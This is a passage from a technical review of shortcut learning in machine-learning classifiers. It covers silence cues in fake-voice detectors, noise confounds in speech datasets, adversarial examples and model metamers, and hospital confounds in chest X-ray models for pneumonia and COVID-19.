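Some of that dependence could be legitimate. Müller and colleagues point out that a synthesiser may not reproduce the faint noise of a real room, so the sound of a silence can be evidence that a recording is fake. The length of a silence is much poorer evidence, since it depends on how someone edited the files. An earlier study by Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, shows how arbitrary length is as a cue. It found that the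 fakes had the longer silences in another part of the 2019 data, where they simulated a real voice played back through a loudspeaker.

When Chettri and colleagues removed the final silence from the test recordings, the error rate of their best single network rose from 6.0% to 19.8%. When they removed it from the training recordings as well, the error rate was 12.9%. The second figure is a better estimate of how well the network can do without the silence, because the network was also trained without it.

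A detector can also be built so that researchers can see when it uses silence. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a detector that adds up evidence from separate components, so researchers can add one that uses only patterns of silence. This component gave very strong evidence of a fake for one kind of synthetic voice that the other components detected poorly.

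### Shortcuts and changes in recording conditions

A detector may do worse on new recordings because a shortcut has stopped working, or because a bad telephone line makes the task harder for any detector. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish the two. They separate the traces that synthesis itself leaves in a voice from incidental choices in producing the files, such as trimming silence, and from later effects such as telephone compression.

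Under their definition, a detector has a shortcut if an incidental choice is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal activity varies with that choice even when the traces of synthesis stay the same. They checked the first condition by comparing the dataset's real and fake recordings. To check the second, they added silence or noise before or after the speech. This can't remove the traces of synthesis in the voice, so a detector that relied only on those traces should give much the same answers.

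The table shows the effect of adding silence to the start of every test recording, real or fake. "Cost" combines missed fakes and false alarms, and lower is better. The last column is calculated from the relative increases that Rubio and colleagues report. Standard augmentation distorts the training recordings with noise, and varied augmentation also trims silence and adds echoes and telephone compression.

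| Training data | Augmentation | Cost, original test | Cost, silence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | standard | 0.004 | about 0.26 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and 5 | standard | 0.006 | about 0.10 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | varied | 0.203 | about 0.18 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and 5 | varied | 0.261 | about 0.52 |

The first detector's almost perfect score clearly depended on the arrangement of silence. Telephone compression raised the cost by similar proportions for the first and third detectors (81% and 68%), as one would expect of a change that makes the task harder for both.

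Rubio and colleagues conclude that varied augmentation stopped the detectors from relying on the silence cue. The third row supports this, but the fourth doesn't, since that detector's cost rose by as much as the first one's. The fourth detector's cost hardly changed or even fell when the researchers altered only the fakes, so the problem may lie in how it treats real recordings. The added silence was also much longer than any in the training data. In addition, the researchers kept each detector's threshold fixed, so a general shift in its scores could raise the cost without making real and fake voices harder to separate.

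Adding ASVspoof 5 to the training data reduced but didn't eliminate the damage for the detector with standard augmentation. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 had trimmed the silences in the test recordings but not the training recordings, so the additional data contained the same cue. Using several datasets may also provide less variety than it seems to. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 datasets and found that many share sources of real speech.

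### Remedies and their effects

The most reliable remedy is to record everyone under the same conditions. Researchers can check existing datasets with software that Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026) released in *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*. It tries to predict the label from the non-speech parts and flags a dataset if the result is better than chance. For flagged datasets, *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* recommends using only transcripts or features based on careful manual annotation. This protects against differences between microphones but loses any useful information in the sound of the voice.

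Processing the recordings has had mixed results. Cleaning removed most of the cue from the Pitt silences. In the Spanish dataset, removing noise didn't help on its own, but evening out the volume before removing noise brought the silence scores closer to chance. Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness features contributed most to their TORGO classifier, which could reflect how far people sat from the microphone. After they gave all the recordings the same average loudness, the classifier relied on other features, but silence alone still gave an F1 of 0.92.

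Another approach is to leave the noise in and stop it from predicting the label. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, took noise from the pauses in patients' recordings and added it to healthy people's recordings, and vice versa. They adjusted the volume so that the ratio of speech to each noise was the same in both groups. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, extended the method to four emotion classes by adding noise from every other class to each recording.

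Both studies started with recordings free of such noise and added a different background noise to each class, so the researchers knew what the shortcut was. The noise had a hundredth of the power of the speech. The table gives accuracy on test recordings with the misleading noise and on clean ones. Guessing would give 50% for Parkinson's disease and 25% for emotion.

| Training | Parkinson's, noisy | Parkinson's, clean | Emotion, noisy | Emotion, clean |
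|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 54.1% | 82.5% | 44.2% |
| Matched, exact noise known | 70.5% | 68.3% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| Matched, noise estimated from pauses | 76.3% | 67.4% | 48.0% | 47.8% |

Matching lowered the inflated scores on recordings with the misleading noise and raised the scores on clean speech, which better measure what the classifier learned about the voice. With estimated noise, the only option for real datasets, the Parkinson's classifier still did better when the misleading noise was present. The emotion classifier didn't, but when the noise was ten times as powerful, it scored 50.1% on noisy recordings and 37.9% on clean ones. Matching also has a drawback, since a classifier trained and tested on the clean emotional speech scored higher, at 59.3%.

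Amiri and colleagues also tried removing the noise with two modern speech-enhancement networks before training. Classifiers trained on the enhanced recordings scored about 75% on test recordings that had gone through the same enhancement, above the 59.3% possible from clean speech. On clean recordings, they scored only 28% and 36%. Evidently, the enhancement left traces that varied with the original noise, and the classifiers used these traces to predict the emotion.

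## Adversarial examples and model metamers

A person can hear a cough or see a grassy background once told to look for it, but classifiers may also respond to patterns too faint for anyone to notice. An adversarial example can reveal this, because it changes the model's answer while differing so slightly from a natural input that people hardly notice. Conversely, a model metamer can look or sound like noise to a person while producing nearly the same activity in the model as a photograph of a cat or a spoken word.

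### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier *f* labels an input *x* correctly as *y*. An attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss ℓ the most without exceeding a size limit ε:

maximise ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Under the "max norm", the limit applies to each value separately, so a limit of 8/255 lets each colour value in a picture change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a particular wrong label.

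Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples with a linear classifier, which adds up its weighted inputs. If the max norm limits the change to each input value to ε, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. With *n* values whose weights have an average size of *m*, the score shifts by ε × *m* × *n*.

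A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value moves one brightness step in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which would turn a score of 3 for "cat" into −2.9. In a picture with only 100 values, the same step would shift the score by 0.004. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, even in the large picture, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If all the weights were the same size, the shift would typically be about 0.015.

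Neural networks aren't linear, but many of their parts are nearly so. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with the network's gradient, which gives the effect of each input value on the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

One such step made a network trained on handwritten digits mislabel 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were a quarter of the brightness range, large enough to see, but people could still read the digits. Later attacks repeat the calculation over many smaller steps.

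An adversarial example shows that a model is sensitive to a change that people ignore, but not which cue determines the label of an unaltered photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues took such examples as a sign that classifiers do not learn the "true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Their own arithmetic doesn't establish this, because small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a summed score even if each weight reflects good evidence for "cat".

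### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

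E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose that two features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and that an attacker can lower the first correlation by only 0.1 but the second by 1. The first feature still has a correlation of 0.5 after the attack. The second feature is useful but non-robust, because its correlation falls to −0.4 and it then indicates the wrong label.

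To test whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels all look wrong to people. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and part of ImageNet.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They chose a target label for each training photograph and altered the photograph slightly until the network returned that label.
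3. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with the target labels.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

One version used random target labels, and the other used a fixed rule that relabeled every cat as a "deer" and every deer as a "dog".

| Training photographs | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
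| Unaltered, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, every visible deer had the label "dog", so a network that learned from the visible animals would call a real deer "dog" and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned what deer have in common from faint changes to pictures of cats.

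If those changes had exploited only a quirk in the first network's weights, they shouldn't have helped a new network classify unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these pictures, as one would expect if different networks learn similar non-robust features.

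The regularities are therefore real in that they predict labels on new photographs from the same collection. But a held-out test can't show whether they come from the animals or from how people gathered and processed the pictures, as with the traffic hum that accompanied the dogs.

### Objections and replies

Some of the success with random labels may come from visible features of the target class, which an attack may strengthen slightly and a new network could then learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label version, so such features could account for part of the 63.3%. It scored 6.8%, below chance, after training on the fixed-rule version, so the new network's fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence.

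Wrong labels can also be informative when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, until it was about 63% accurate, and collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs and the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Wallace concludes that the labels contain information about what the first network had learned. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, largely accept this. If the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the new one can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and many frog pictures do have green backgrounds. They point out that the new network learns something useful only if the first network's errors depend on features that also predict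 the right labels.

Not all adversarial examples have this property. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures to fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random weights, still classified them correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of attack. In the table, "visible content" is the share of test answers that match the label given to the visible object in training, such as "dog" for a deer.

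| Attack | Also fools a new network | New network, right answers | New network, visible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, max norm | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, Euclidean norm | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's alterations, so they were "bugs" in one network and not features of the data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. The table supports both sides on this point, but it gives less support to their further claim that networks learn the hidden pattern more readily than the visible one. That was true for the standard Euclidean attack, but under the max norm networks learned the visible content more readily.

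*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common the two kinds are by checking whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random weights. About a third of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the copies when each colour value could change by up to 3/255, compared with only 0.1% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among the smallest changes, while standard attacks that allow larger changes mostly use patterns that several networks have learned.

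A pattern that helps one kind of training may not help another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one dataset from the features of a standard network (non-robust features) and another from those of a network trained to resist attacks (robust features). A new classifier trained with labels kept 65% of the performance it reached with the original photographs when it was given the non-robust features, and 88% with the robust ones. A diffusion model kept 14% and 86%, respectively. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts for a particular kind of training. However, the comparison favours training with labels, because the features came from networks trained that way. A pattern can also be a real regularity without helping every kind of training.

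A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. This is possible if only a few features are active at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Features stored this way overlap slightly, so an attacker can weakly activate many irrelevant ones whose overlaps add up to a false "dog". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that small networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and that training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet-18 they measured superposition only indirectly, by how accurately a second network could reconstruct its activity from a few components. The activity of robust networks was easier to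 reconstruct, which could mean that they have less superposition or that they discard detail. If this explanation is right, a change that turns "cat" into "dog" may contain little that is specific to dogs.

### What people make of adversarial images

These changes can affect people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool several networks at once. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on control pictures, for which the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it. This degrades the picture to a similar degree.

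In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

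Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an image. People chose the machine's label over an alternative at rates well above chance. But many of the images were clearly visible abstract patterns built to fool a network, and people can guess a machine's label without agreeing with it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement was weaker than these results suggest and depended heavily on the images and the alternative labels.

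These results suggest that people and networks differ in degree, since human vision is also sensitive to at least some non-robust features. But the effect on people is much weaker. The changes slightly shift which of two vases people pick as more catlike, though they still see both as vases, while a network can confidently give the wrong label.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, reduced the digit network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. Crawford and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 under a much stronger, 100-step attack.

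| Largest change to any value | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

These 2026 results show that the protection is still incomplete. The network lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, and most of its resistance disappeared when the perturbation limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. These figures are for a common design, not the most robust network reported.

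Adversarial training changes which cues a network uses. To change the patterns that several copies of a network shared, Crawford and colleagues had to move each value by up to 0.013 on average for standard networks and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, made bugs rarer but left the figure at 0.013, so it protected the network against bugs without teaching it sturdier features.

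More robust features are not necessarily closer to the concept. After adversarial training, the ResNet-50's shape bias rose but its shape score fell. A classifier that labels a large area of grass "cow" could also resist attacks while relying on a shortcut, because tiny changes to an image can't easily remove the grass.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to make a network robust through its training data alone. They built training pictures that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network scored 42.2% against changes of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for the standard network, but only 2.0% at 8/255. The training data therefore affect robustness, but removing fragile features from a dataset doesn't reliably prevent a new network from learning others.

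### Making a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested what networks ignore. An invariance is a difference in the input that makes no difference to a system's response. People recognise a word whoever says it, for example. The researchers made metamers as follows:

1. They recorded a network's activity at one stage of its processing for a natural photograph or a two-second clip of speech.
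2. They started with random noise and measured how far its activity at that stage was from the recorded activity.
3. They adjusted the noise step by step, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the two nearly matched.
4. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of natural inputs and the network gave it the same label as the original.

Each stage gets its information only from the stage before, so if two inputs produce matching responses at one stage, their responses also match at all later stages. Earlier stages may still respond differently to the two inputs, because the network has not yet discarded the differences between them.

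People sorted the pictures into 16 categories and identified the word in the middle of each speech clip from a list of 793. They recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Their recognition fell at later stages, to roughly chance at the last stages of the vision networks and sharply for both speech networks. Many of these late metamers looked or sounded like noise. The networks' own recognition stayed high, as the method required.

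This happened in all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets. It also happened in networks trained without labels, so training with labels is not the only cause. People's wrong answers to late-stage pictures showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that they saw no object at all rather than mistaking one object for another.

The experiment is strong evidence that these networks discard information that people need for recognition, but it doesn't identify the cue that makes a network label an ordinary cat "cat". A network could depend on shape in photographs and still accept some kinds of noise, since it was never trained to reject them. Passing the test would also prove little. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the originals.

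### Which changes helped

Training on stylised pictures, which had reduced texture bias, didn't make metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training did, for both pictures and speech, while training with random changes of the same size didn't help as much. For the speech networks, adversarial training worked better when the researchers attacked the cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear, than when they attacked the waveform. Even so, for every network tested, people recognised metamers from the late stages less well than natural pictures and sounds.

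Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth pictures to the procedure that generates the noisy-looking metamers. People then recognised more of them, but fewer than with adversarial training.

Resistance to attack doesn't explain why some networks have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the more robust ones tended to have more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally hard to attack, yet one had metamers that were much easier to recognise, mainly those from its middle stages. That version blurred its internal maps before shrinking them, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other began with filters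 modelled on the primate visual cortex.

A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail the other, because they detect opposite faults. Adversarial attacks work when a network responds to differences that people ignore, whereas metamers are unrecognisable when the network misses differences that people notice. For example, a classifier that used only average loudness would be hard to fool with tiny changes, but any noise with the same average loudness as a spoken word would be a metamer of that word.

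Many of a network's invariances are specific to that network. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and across all the networks and stages, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks. Individual people might have their own invariances too, but testing for them in the same way would require access to all the activity in a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such invariances, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

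### Metamers for several models, and for people

If metamers are hard to recognise because of the peculiarities of single networks, a metamer that has to match several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting each picture for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps for the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. With four convolutional networks, the pictures stayed recognisable even when they were matched at a point 80% of the way through each network. On average, other networks correctly labelled about 42% of late-stage metamers, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' previous experiments.

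Groups of vision transformers did less well. Adversarially trained transformers produced pictures that looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them. Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are closer to human vision in this respect. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured recognition with other networks and image-quality scores, not with people. Feather and colleagues found that networks and people have trouble with the same metamers, but those metamers came from single networks, and the relationship may differ for pictures designed for several networks.

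In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured human metamers directly. They altered a photograph's texture statistics, as computed at an early, middle or late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People saw the original and the altered version for 200 milliseconds each, then said which of the two a third picture matched. The program used their answers to adjust the size of the next alteration, to find the point where people began to notice a difference.

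People were less sensitive to changes in the early layer's statistics than in the late layer's. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network resembles human vision less in its early processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancies in late stages. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Kamao and colleagues asked whether two pictures looked the same, and people can notice a change in a cat's fur and still recognise the cat.

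## Tests on new data and failures in use

Model metamers are unlikely to occur by accident, but classifiers in use regularly receive inputs unlike their training data, such as a foggy photograph or an X-ray from another hospital. Out-of-distribution tests measure accuracy on such inputs. A drop in accuracy can have causes other than a shortcut, and some shortcuts still produce correct labels on new data.

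### Damaged pictures, drawings and new viewpoints

| What changes | Example | Cues it may disrupt | Other reasons for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | ImageNet-C | fine texture | the object is harder to see |
| Style | ImageNet-R | natural colours and surfaces | drawings leave out detail |
| Viewpoint and background | ObjectNet | the object's usual setting | familiar parts are out of sight |
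| Place or institution | another hospital's X-rays | traces of the equipment | different patients or labelling rules |

ImageNet-C (2019) adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. ObjectNet (2019) contains photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual rooms. ImageNet-R (2021) collects paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories.

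Whether a test is out of distribution depends on the model's training data. *LAION-C* reports that blurred, noisy and foggy pictures are easy to find in LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training, so a high ImageNet-C score may only mean that a model saw such distortions in training. The paper's replacement for ImageNet-C uses six distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

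The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six image distortions. The best model and the best person did about equally well on three, including the mosaic, and the best model did much better on the other three, including the stickers. The comparison uses the best performers on each distortion, so no single model necessarily beat people on all six. The test was still difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced.

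To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, the researchers trained a large vision transformer on the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on them rose from 57% to 88%, so its earlier errors didn't mean the objects had become unrecognisable. The researchers suspect the retrained model used cues people wouldn't, so its new score is poor evidence that it recognises objects as people do.

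Training on misleading pictures can also improve accuracy on pictures with unfamiliar misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two open vision-language models on pictures in which a spurious cue suggests the wrong answer, then tested them on other types of cue. Accuracy rose as the share of such pictures in training increased, but accuracy on pictures without a misleading cue fell. One would expect this drop if the models had relied on spurious cues to get some ordinary pictures right and the training reduced that reliance.

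### Two hospitals

Suppose hospital A has 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and hospital B has 100 patients, of whom one is ill. A program can recognise only which hospital a patient is from, so it labels everyone at A "ill" and everyone at B "well". It correctly labels 30 of the 31 ill patients, a sensitivity of 97%, and 99 of the 169 well patients, a specificity of 59%.

The AUC compares each ill patient with each well one, which gives 31 × 169 = 5,239 pairs. The program ranks the ill patient higher in the 30 × 99 = 2,970 pairs where the ill patient is at A and the well one at B. It gets the order wrong in 70 pairs and gives both patients the same score in 2,199. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (2,970 + 1,099.5)/5,239, or 0.78. Within either hospital every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, because the program uses no signs of the disease.

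Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

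They then trained convolutional networks on one or both of these sources and tested them on new patients. The table gives the AUC.

| Training X-rays | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources performed very well on the pooled patients, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. Most of its advantage on the pooled patients evidently came from giving higher scores to Mount Sinai patients.

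The network's score of 0.815 in Indiana is slightly higher than its score within either of the hospitals it was trained on. The fall from 0.931 that Zech and colleagues emphasise therefore reflects the inflated pooled score more than any difficulty with Indiana's X-rays. The Indiana figure is also uncertain, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

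| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the label, the networks did equally well at familiar and new hospitals. As the hospital became more predictive, their scores rose at the familiar hospitals but not in Indiana. Scores in Indiana appeared to fall, but this is less certain because there were few cases there.

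The hospital was easy to detect from an X-ray. Another network, trained to identify the source, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It responded strongly to the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Covering the markers wouldn't have hidden the source, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

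Such confounds also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, many researchers combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other people from a different source. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Clinical speech datasets have similar but less extreme confounds.

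DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. The positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region.

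DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop:

- **Model size.** Large networks might be especially prone to learning confounds, but two simpler models had the same problem.
- **Visible signs of disease.** Published figures probably show clear cases, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps nothing visible on the X-ray. The drop remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

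They also swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This shows directly that the networks depended on the markers, which the drop in accuracy alone could not show.

Later audits looked for such cues in the datasets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether sharpness or contrast could separate positive from negative cases. Each could do so in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other confounds, such as patients' ages. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and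 *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Texture in photographs that models get wrong

Conflict images are artificial, so they can't show how often a misleading texture causes errors in ordinary photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure this. They ran 362,880 pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "waffled", through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and recorded the object labels it gave. The model labelled over 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%, with at least 96% confidence. Many of the associations made sense, such as "window screen" for grids.

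To identify the texture in a photograph, the researchers compared the network's output for it with the network's typical output for each texture and chose the closest match. A category's dominant texture was the most common match among its photographs. Across the models they tested, accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs with their category's dominant texture than on those without it.

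Hoak and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that people chose because ImageNet models confidently mislabel them. More than 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the dominant one for their true category. In up to 60%, the texture matched the category the network had wrongly chosen. They conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

The method can't support that conclusion, because it infers the texture from the network's output. Suppose the network classifies a picture frame as a window screen because both are rectangular. The output will resemble the network's output for grids, so the method will record a grid texture even if the picture contains none. The method is therefore likely to record a mismatched texture for any confident mistake, whatever its cause.

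Ten people checked the method on ordinary ImageNet photographs by choosing one of four textures for each. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed", so the method detects some real textures. A fairer test would have people label the textures first, without knowing the network's answers, and then compare the network's accuracy on usual and unusual textures.

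### Fake voices from other datasets

Detectors of synthetic speech also tend to do worse on other datasets. Ahmadiadli, Zhang and Khan (2025), in *Beyond Identity*, trained a convolutional network on spectrograms from ASVspoof 2019, then tested it on three other datasets after retraining only its last layer for each. Its F1 score fell from 0.68 on ASVspoof to 0.17 on ADD 2022, whose recordings include background noise and music.

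F1 can be misleading here because it depends on the mix of real and fake recordings. The network scored 0.78 on a dataset called In-The-Wild, apparently better than on ASVspoof. But the researchers' F1 measures how well the network identifies real recordings, which make up 64% of that test set, so always answering "real" would also score 0.78. Equal error rates, for which guessing gives 50%, are easier to compare:

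| Test recordings | Original network | After training on swapped frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| ADD 2022 | 43.0% | 27.0% |
| FoR | 49.3% | 59.2% |
| In-The-Wild | 37.7% | 33.1% |

Even with a new last layer, the original network did little better than guessing on two of the three datasets. Its training on ASVspoof evidently did little to help it detect these other fakes.

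Ahmadiadli and colleagues argue that the network failed because it had learned whose voices tended to be real or fake. They didn't measure this directly, and the datasets also differ in their speech synthesisers, background noise and recording conditions, which could also explain the failure. To separate these explanations, one could test the network on new speakers with familiar synthesisers, and on familiar speakers with new synthesisers.

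As a remedy, the researchers replaced a random band of frequencies in a fake recording with the same band from a real recording of the same speaker. The network first learned to detect the replacement, a task in which knowing the speaker didn't help, and then trained again on real and fake speech. Its error rate fell on two of the new datasets but rose on FoR to worse than guessing. The improvements may have come from learning traces that are less specific to the speaker, as the researchers believe, or from training on more varied sound.

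### What passing or failing can mean

Some inputs are hard to recognise whether or not a classifier uses a shortcut, such as speech on a bad telephone line or a bobcat half hidden behind a bush at night. Comparing models with people on the same pictures, as the LAION-C researchers did, helps to identify such cases. In comparisons between hospitals, the standard for applying a label may also differ. At Mount Sinai, for instance, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources.

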